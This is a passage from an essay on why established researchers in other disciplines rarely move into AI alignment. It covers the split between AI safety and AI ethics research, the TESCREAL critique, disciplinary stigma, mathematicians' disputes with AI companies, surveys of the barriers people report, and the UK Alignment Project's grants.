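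These numbers exaggerate the gap. From the arithmetic, the 83.1% seems to exclude authors whose papers contained both safety and ethics keywords, who made up 51% of the group. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so much of that concentration would exist without any divide. Their more convincing evidence is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% expected by chance.

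In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analyzed 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 confronted the other field. Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%).

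Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the 95.4% figure doesn't measure hostility. A paper on making image recognition more reliable, for example, may have no reason to discuss biased hiring. The scores are also somewhat subjective, since the two researchers' ratings at first agreed only weakly to moderately with the model's.

Even without hostility, this separation can make alignment unattractive to an anthropologist. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that almost no safety papers used participatory methods, in which researchers work with the people an AI system affects. *Whose Safety?* found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. An anthropologist who moved into alignment could therefore be leaving colleagues who share their methods to join people those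 colleagues distrust.

The distrust is mutual. Many ethics researchers think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms, while some engineers find calls for "justice" too vague to build into a model. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, a more detailed account of the 17 interviews, includes the complaint that the field's "computer science and math kids" undervalue other disciplines. A commenter found this plausible but warned that "interdisciplinary" can be a buzzword that invites bad research.

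Some of this discomfort comes from computer science in general. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe feeling like outsiders in technical AI research. In one class exercise, they had to delete unusual patients from a set of medical records as "noise", although they belonged to the same groups as those patients. A sociologist might also feel like an outsider in a computer science laboratory with no effective altruists.

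The fields do meet over the question of which values an AI system should follow. About 31% of the papers that tried to bridge them dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. A moral philosopher could work on this question without choosing a side. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would include a sociologist's research on biased hiring software. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it conflicts with the way many AI safety researchers talk about their work.

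### The critique by Gebru and Torres

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideas behind the field. In a 2024 paper, they group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to transform human bodies and minds, and longtermists think the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

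Gebru and Torres trace these movements to the eugenics of a century ago, partly through their ideas about IQ. As *Whose Safety?* summarises the argument, the movements promise that superintelligent AI will create a utopia and warn of an apocalypse if it goes wrong. This makes building it first seem urgent and makes racism and other present harms seem minor by comparison.

Torres spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argued that the profit motive explains half or less of the race to build human-level AI, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of this movement. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue containing the paper, concluded from it that engineers should build AI for specific tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, so that it would be easier to understand and control.

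*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a related charge of elitism. Some ethics researchers think wealthy people focus on extinction because AI is unlikely to harm them unless it harms everyone else first.

One reply is that an idea's history doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation while promoting eugenics, and statisticians still use correlation. Gebru and Torres could answer that longtermism, unlike correlation, is a view about whose welfare matters. But people can worry about extinction, which would kill poor people as well as rich ones, without being longtermists. Gowers, for example, counted only people alive today when he calculated how many lives mathematicians might save.

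The label also fits many people badly. Ahmed said that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that AI safety researchers are all strong longtermists or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

The argument about the companies is harder to dismiss. People who took superintelligence seriously, including some who feared it, helped found the firms now competing to build it. An academic who rejects everything Gebru and Torres say about eugenics can still question the community's judgement because of this.

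### Does friction select the right people?

Some members think it is useful that the field is hard to enter. One commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggested that friction might be good because it filters for people who are really committed. The commenter acknowledged that family obligations can stop even people who care a lot, but still called such filters "underrated".

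The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1992 that strict religious groups can become stronger by demanding sacrifices, because this keeps out people who would contribute little. A small alignment team might likewise want to avoid hiring someone who only wants a fashionable job.

The same demand is much harder for some people to meet than for others. Moving to Berkeley for an uncertain three-month post may be an adventure for a recent graduate, but a 50-year-old with two children and five doctoral students would have to let other people down, so their refusal is weak evidence of how seriously they take the danger. The demand also excludes people who care about alignment but dislike the community, and they may be the most likely to notice its mistakes. A demanding piece of research would test commitment to the problem more directly.

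### How far has growth diluted these norms?

Alignment researchers are no longer a small circle who all know one another. *Whose Safety?* found that safety research grew from 0.5% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,290. Most of the people who wrote these papers have probably never been part of the effective altruist and rationalist social scene in Berkeley. Ahmed also noticed that as the community spread, newcomers joined for different reasons than the early members had.

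The change is probably uneven. A small, close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism still funds many training programmes, and knowing the community can still help applicants get jobs. Nobody seems to have tracked the norms themselves, and growth in the number of papers doesn't show whether the people who set priorities have changed.

Established researchers from other fields can avoid much of the culture, depending on how they enter alignment. A complexity theorist who works on it from their current post needs only a problem and perhaps a co-author. Government institutes hire and handle complaints under civil service rules. Companies have formal personnel departments, though their safety teams may include many people from the community. A fellowship or non-profit job in Berkeley probably involves the most contact with the community, especially if colleagues also live together.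 Probabilities and talk of extinction are harder to avoid on any route, because many alignment researchers use them to decide what to work on.

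## What do colleagues in the home discipline think of the move?

Researchers can avoid Berkeley's social scene, but they still depend on the opinions of people in their own discipline, who review their grant applications, write letters for their promotions, invite them to speak and decide whether to hire their students. If these peers think alignment is unserious, working on it can hurt a researcher's career, however sure the researcher is that it matters.

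When competition is close, a single sceptic can change the outcome. Suppose a funder supports proposals that average at least 4.5 out of 5 from three referees. A mathematician who scores 5, 5 and 4 averages 4.67 and gets the grant. If the third referee thinks the topic is science fiction and gives it a 3, the average falls to 4.33 and the proposal is rejected. A tenured professor would still have a job, but a student who wrote a thesis on the same topic may face a similar sceptic on every hiring committee.

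Nobody seems to have measured this kind of stigma for alignment, for example by checking whether referees score the same proposal lower when it mentions AI safety. A low score alone wouldn't prove stigma, because the pivot penalty suggests that newcomers to any subject may do worse.

There is more evidence that researchers fear stigma, and the fear can keep them away even if it is mistaken. This can happen through what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Ten economists in a department might all take alignment seriously while each assumes that the other nine would laugh. None of them would mention it, and the silence would seem to confirm what they assumed.

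### From "very fringe" to a hot topic

Most of the testimony comes from people who work on AI. In a Transformer article from around late 2025, David Krueger said academics had until quite recently dismissed the field as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra drew a comparison with religious recruitment. Saphra also called safety research a "super, super hot topic" and said academia had no shortage of students for it. But she was talking about computer science, and a subject can be popular with students before the professors who make appointments think well of it.

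The most detailed account is *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022). Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics over several years. Some conversations were long, and others were brief chats beside a poster that invited questions.

Most people were more open than he had expected. They usually let him make his case, and many asked how they could contribute. But they disliked alarmism and took him less seriously if he began with human extinction. Some seemed to think anyone who did so wanted attention. He had more success with technical problems, such as how hard it is to see why a model gives a particular answer, or what might happen if a powerful system became uncontrollable.

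Hobbhahn's listeners also knew that working on safety could hurt their careers. They worried they might not be able to publish or that other academics wouldn't take them seriously. Even those who agreed the problem was big rarely changed what they did. Some preferred to describe their existing research as safety work, which he admits he had done himself.

This is good evidence that curiosity was more common than open contempt, but most of the people were PhD students, and the two largest events where he showed his poster were for students of machine learning. Academics who stop at a poster about AI safety are probably more curious than those who walk past. People may also be more polite to a student's face than in an anonymous review.

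The postdocs and professors Hobbhahn met were the most dismissive, though he spoke to only a handful of professors and some were intrigued. Professors' views matter because they sit on grant and hiring panels. Hobbhahn suggests that both groups were dismissive because their status depends on their current field, they had much more experience than he did, and they had seen earlier excitement about AI come to nothing. The last reason applies less to a chemist, who hasn't spent a career watching AI fall short of expectations.

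Hobbhahn already found the subject much easier to discuss in 2022 than three years earlier, although he had also become more senior and better at explaining it. He published his post in October 2022, about seven weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Reviewing it about a year later, he wrote that people had become much more receptive. By then, however, he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so his review offers little evidence about academics. He guessed that fewer than one in ten people meaningfully changed their actions.

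### Mathematicians and the AI companies

The best recent evidence on a discipline outside machine learning comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduced on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

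The "misalignment" in the declaration's title is mainly between AI companies, which use famous problems to show off their models, and mathematicians, who want to understand why the answers are true. The medallists object that companies rush to announce solutions without explaining the new ideas properly or citing earlier work. They also worry about how students will learn, since supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills rather than to get the answer. The declaration isn't mainly about AI systems with the wrong aims, but it does connect these complaints to "broader alignment issues" affecting other professions and society as a whole.

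The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has changed before, for instance when they began to use computers, and that they can work together to understand an AI's proof as they do a very long human one.

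Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but refused to sign the medallists' declaration, which calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) places that view at one end of a spectrum. Some mathematicians mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. He didn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that they had the wrong temperament. He also stressed that he was not joining an opposing camp, because he feared that the community might become bitterly divided.

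The anger continued after OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on 6 October. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) calls them "atrociously written" and says that they break mathematicians' rules on giving credit, although some contain tremendous ideas. He thinks mathematicians should put their effort into how they hire, publish and train students, because they have far more control over these than over the companies.

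None of this is hostility to alignment research. Anger at AI companies may even lead people to welcome a colleague who studies how the companies' products go wrong, but the same people may be much less pleased if that colleague takes a job at OpenAI.

### A public letter about extinction

Five days after the medallists' declaration, the 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society sent their letter about existential risk. Green invited other mathematicians to add their names, and the total reached almost 200 within a day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Hobbhahn had found in 2022 that extinction was a bad way to open a conversation, but by 2026 some of Britain's leading mathematicians were discussing it publicly under their own names.

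It would be hard to call the topic disreputable in mathematics after that. But signing a letter takes only a few minutes, and people may feel safer when eminent colleagues have signed first. A mathematician could support the letter and still think a talented number theorist should stay in number theory.

Public attention to extinction risk also grew in September, when resignations from AI companies made the news. Gowers had been drafting a post on the subject, but after it "suddenly became a hot topic" he had to discard the draft and start again. He had already sat beside Jessica Wang, another mathematician who had turned to AI safety, at a conference dinner, and she gave him a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Mathematicians could apparently discuss extinction risk, at least with each other.

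### Suspicion of company ties

Links with AI companies now seem to damage a mathematician's reputation more than an interest in AI risk does. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states in its second sentence that none of the signatories has "any significant involvement with AI companies". This makes the letter's warning more credible, but it also meant that Terence Tao couldn't sign.

Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before he signed the medallists' declaration. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao later wrote with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement". When Gowers explained why he hadn't signed, he volunteered that OpenAI had given him early access to models and free use of its best ones, but had never paid him. He hoped this would stop people from dismissing his argument because of who he was.

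Martin Hairer, another medallist, signed the declaration and was still met with suspicion. He joined a nine-member advisory group on mathematics and AI, which began with OpenAI's response to the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, published the day after the group was announced, Hairer (2026) complained of a "torrent of misinformation". He wrote that the members were unpaid, that no one from OpenAI took part in their conversations, and that they had accepted no limits on what they could say in public apart from confidentiality.

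Jacob Tsimerman drew harsh criticism for joining OpenAI, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. Critics of such a move could object to the employer, the loss to mathematics or the subject of AI safety, and only the last objection would be stigma against alignment. In one of the milder jokes, about wasted talent, the machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", BetaKit reports.

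Tsimerman's earlier writing about AI risk seems to have done him little harm. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity, and a year later he won the Fields Medal. But a prize committee looking at his proof of a famous conjecture had little reason to care about a side project, and a less successful mathematician might not be treated as leniently.

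These cases all come from mathematics, where AI companies have upset people in a particular way, but they suggest that colleagues' reactions depend on how a researcher moves into alignment. A project at the researcher's own university, funded by a government institute, raises fewer questions about loyalty than a job at a frontier lab.

### Other disciplines

There is much less evidence from economics, psychology, physics and philosophy. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how hiring or grant panels in these fields treat alignment and how they treat other unfamiliar topics.

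The behavioural scientist who commented on Hobbhahn's post found colleagues in psychology, anthropology and economics interested in alignment, but also noticed that academics' reactions varied with their politics. Left-leaning academics often responded more to concerns about biased algorithms and lost jobs, while conservatives were surprisingly receptive to arguments about extinction. A psychologist who has heard only one of these arguments may therefore misjudge what colleagues would think of the others.

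Some well-known people in these fields have taken up alignment openly. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and the physicist Eva Silverstein have accepted public grants for it, and *Philosophical Studies* has published work on existential risk from AI. So the subject isn't taboo in their disciplines. But those researchers already had secure reputations, and a list of grants doesn't include people who stayed away because they feared what their colleagues would think.

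### Does seniority protect people?

Tenure protects a professor's salary, but not their next grant, their invitations or their students' job prospects. Full professors no longer need a promotion, so they can risk some disapproval. Associate professors still need one, and the senior colleagues who will judge them may be the most sceptical people in the department, judging by Hobbhahn's few conversations with professors.

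Fame helps protect researchers from being called cranks. When Gowers says he takes extinction seriously, other mathematicians are likely to read his reasons before dismissing him. Fame protects researchers less from suspicion about their motives, as Hairer's experience shows, and may even attract it, because companies have more to gain from a famous name.

Researchers without a Fields Medal can still influence how colleagues see the work. Hobbhahn found that PhD students and postdocs tended to take a paper seriously, even before peer review, but not a blog post. He also had the best results when he suggested a problem close to someone's existing research. A statistician could truthfully tell their department that they are studying how to detect rare failures in AI systems, without taking a position on whether AI could cause extinction.

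One commenter on Hobbhahn's post objected that if people avoid mentioning extinction, academics will go on confusing AI safety with topics such as self-driving cars. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did turn to extinction after about half an hour, but he thought it was more persuasive to say that experts were highly uncertain than to say that everyone was going to die. He expected claims that AI would transform the world very soon to make most people "think you're crazy". That claim probably sounds much less crazy now, at least to mathematicians.

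## Which barriers stop people in practice, and what happens when they are lowered?

A barrier can be real without stopping many people. For example, a strict grants office makes no difference to a physicist who has never heard of alignment. A few surveys and an advisory service have compared the barriers people report, and in 2025 a British grant programme lowered several of them at once.

### What people say stops them

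In 2024 the organiser of a group that supports AI safety in Australia and New Zealand asked people there about 17 barriers (*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel …*). Of the 37 respondents, 17 already worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. A lack of well-paid local jobs scored highest (3.11) and a lack of mentorship second (3.03), though the gap between them means little with so few respondents. Confusion about how much they needed to learn came third.

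A professor in Melbourne who plans to keep their post doesn't need a local job but would still benefit from a mentor. Only 21 of the 37 were in technical work or aiming for it, so at most 21 were established researchers moving into alignment, and probably far fewer.

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran a survey that separated academics from people in industry. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, academics were less concerned about funding than industry staff were. They were more interested in reading lists, overviews and ideas for problems, while industry staff cared more about jobs, internships and fellowships.

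This makes sense, because a professor already has a salary and mainly needs to know what to work on. But funding may become a bigger concern once someone has chosen a project and tries to hire a student. Only 27 academics answered the question about missing information, and only 31 answered the one about what would help. "Academia" could include doctoral students and machine-learning researchers, so the samples may have included almost no established researchers from outside machine learning.

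One of the survey's organisers commented that about half the respondents probably came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The organiser also recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that already existed. That range is too wide to use as a statistic, but it suggests that better publicity would have solved some of the problem. *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* contains the organiser's replies to respondents' wishes, including requests for a list of resources and for the chance to work with someone more experienced. People in Australia and New Zealand were still asking for mentors three years later.

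Successif, which gives free career advice to people moving into work on AI risk, has spoken to more senior people than either survey reached, holding over 400 sessions with more than 200 mid-career and senior professionals. Two of the most common problems were not knowing where to start and self-doubt. Experienced people told themselves they were too old or had nothing to contribute. Some also felt guilty towards their family, team or employer, or worried about money and moving.

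Successif noticed that some people study for too long because studying feels safer than applying for jobs. Applying sooner makes sense for a manager who already has the skills an organisation needs. It is riskier for a mathematician, who without enough study could spend a year proving something that alignment researchers already know. Successif also suggests trying an open research question, which suits a mathematician better.

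These observations don't include counts, so they can't show which problem stops the most people. The advisers also see only people who have asked for help, and are likely to notice the problems that advice can solve. Successif's examples of its clients' jobs include machine-learning engineer, product manager and research manager, but no professor of a subject outside machine learning.

All three sources leave out people who never considered the move, and there may be a lot of them. Someone who has never heard of AI alignment, for example, won't list mentorship as a barrier. Only 39% of the AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed had heard of alignment. That was before ChatGPT, and far more people must have heard of alignment since. But if most of those AI researchers hadn't heard of it then, many economists and chemists probably hadn't either.

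### What happened when a fund lowered several barriers

The UK's Alignment Project is the closest thing to a practical test of lowering these barriers. When it opened in July 2025, the UK government said it would "remove key barriers" to alignment research. It offered grants, up to £5 million of cloud computing in total, and contact with experts, and it published research questions for many disciplines. Researchers could apply from their existing posts. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, invited people who "may have never considered this topic before".

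The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI, and the funded projects were in eight countries.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First applications | 800+ | |
| Shortlisted | 101 | At most 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% |

The overall success rate was therefore at most 7.5%. The £27 million would average £450,000 per project across 60 projects. Even if all 800 applicants had asked for only the usual minimum of £50,000, their requests would have totalled £40 million.

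Many more researchers evidently wanted to do this work than the fund could support, but it is hard to say how many were newcomers. Some applicants were already in the field and may have had their projects ready before the fund existed. Others may have described their usual research as alignment to get a grant, as some academics Hobbhahn met had done with AI safety. One person could also submit several applications.

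Applying was fairly easy, too. The first form asked for no more than 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned outputs and 200 on the budget. A professor could write that in a day or two, so an application is much weaker evidence of commitment than a decision to take leave. But applications were open for only six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September. Someone who first heard of alignment in August would have had to learn enough during the summer holidays to propose a project, so some good outsiders may have missed the deadline.

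The fund also changed several things at once, so the number of applications doesn't show why people applied. An economist might have applied because of the money, the list of questions or the British government's reputation. There was no comparison group, such as universities that received the list of questions without the offer of money.

### Did the money reach outsiders?

Some of the grants went to established outsiders who stayed at their universities, including Bergemann and Morris in economics and Silverstein in physics. The 60 projects span mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields, according to the institute's announcement, which doesn't give the number of recipients who were new to alignment.

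A researcher's department doesn't reliably show whether they work outside machine learning. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names two professors of management science and engineering, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, and a statistician, John Duchi. Van Roy has spent much of his career on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. He will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. Duchi leads a project with the other two on what data AI systems need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

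Other recipients already worked in AI. Three AI researchers in Tübingen won two years of funding, enough to pay five people full-time, to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), one of the first papers to credit a grant from the project, is about training language models.

The fund's rules help explain why insiders had an advantage. Assessors judged whether each team had the expertise and track record to carry out its project, and applicants had to list up to five relevant publications or other outputs. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that career changers without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to be approved. A chemist who wanted to start studying how models reason would have had much less to show than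 an auction theorist, who could cite decades of work on incentives.

Grants couldn't pay for training either, because the institute expected teams to have the skills already. That rule is reasonable for projects lasting 6 to 24 months, as the institute recommended. But outsiders must then learn the background in their own time, and confusion about how much to learn was one of the main barriers in Australia and New Zealand.

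Applicants got expert help only after they were shortlisted, when they spent about a month working with a researcher from the institute who could correct a misunderstanding or suggest a better method. Roughly 700 others weren't shortlisted and received no individual feedback, so a statistician among them wouldn't know whether their idea was old, badly explained or less urgent than the winning ideas.

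Some problems at universities also remained. The fund paid monthly in arrears, so a university normally had to spend the money first. It didn't intend to cover a full four-year doctorate, and it would end a grant if the recipient moved to another university. It also decided any limits on publication case by case, which might worry a professor already uneasy about company money.

Even with these rules, the programme attracted eminent outsiders who might otherwise never have worked on alignment, and they gave up very little to try it. It was a good test of whether researchers with a relevant record would take up a project while keeping their current jobs. It provides much weaker evidence about people who first need to learn the subject, and almost none about who would resign to work on it.

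### A second round that didn't open as planned

In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the project's website repeated this. The UK AI Security Institute later changed the notice, without explaining why, to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants.

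The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds. Anyone who spent the spring revising lost their best chance to use that work, at least for now. After a disappointment like this, an established researcher can return to their usual subject and may not come back to alignment. Funders who want to attract outsiders probably need to offer grants on a predictable schedule, so that a professor can start learning about alignment one year and apply the next.

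### Would workshops and transition grants work better?

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* focuses on accomplished people who haven't yet decided to work on AI safety. It proposes inviting them to a short workshop, giving transition grants to those who want to change career, and then matching them with advisers or a co-founder for a new organisation. BlueDot already offers career transition grants, but the post argues that a grant can't help someone who has no reason to apply.

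The post asks whether an event modelled on Praxis, which was for champion debaters, could work for mathematicians and physicists. The Praxis organisers used competition results to choose whom to invite, sent the invitees some reading, and held two days of talks and discussions. They then helped interested participants with applications.

The invitation is the best part of this plan. It reaches people the surveys miss, and someone who doubts that they have anything to contribute may believe an organiser who has read their work and says they do. Organisers could find good mathematicians through their papers as easily as they found good debaters through their results. But they would need to look beyond prizewinners, because famous people already get invitations.

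The post doesn't report how many debaters later took up AI safety, so Praxis shows how to run such an event but is not yet evidence that it works. The estimate that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could teach people enough about AI safety is mainly about communications, operations and management. Most alignment research requires much more preparation. One commenter doubted that people can learn to see the field from another perspective without more support.

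The post also recommends leaving out the field's internal disagreements, on the grounds that motivated participants will learn about them later. This would be a mistake with scientists, who can't choose a problem sensibly without knowing, for example, that experts disagree about whether today's methods will work on much more capable systems. Some would also feel misled when they found out.

The argument that fellowships for beginners fail senior people is convincing about the fellowships' terms, but it rests on reasoning and secondhand stories, and there is no estimate of how many people would have come on better terms. The 2026 interviews with experienced professionals support the argument but included no group of academic scientists. Some commenters on the post also defended making entry a little difficult as a test of commitment.

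A transition grant replaces some lost income, but a professor who resigns still has no post to return to when it runs out. For most established researchers, a teaching buy-out would be a better use of the money. Matching people with co-founders makes sense for a manager who wants to start a non-profit, but a number theorist is more likely to need a co-author.

Some newer programmes, such as Anthropic's paid placements, offer senior people better terms. By November 2026, cleverhack's directory listed another, M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Both are too new to show how many participants stay in the field.

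### Which barriers apply to which route

A workshop may change someone's mind about the danger, while a grant to their university may help only if they stay there. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each barrier matters to a typical established outsider. "Yes" means it usually does, "partly" that it depends on the person or the terms, and "no" that it rarely does.

| Barrier | Project from present post | Temporary leave | Non-profit or government job | AI company job |
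|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the danger | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Literature on forums | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Few well-posed problems | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Credentials that don't carry over | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty of returning to the home field | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of computing or model access | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
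| University rules on grants | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Lower pay | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Moving house or getting a visa | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Ethics of the money | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Community culture | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reputation in the home field | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
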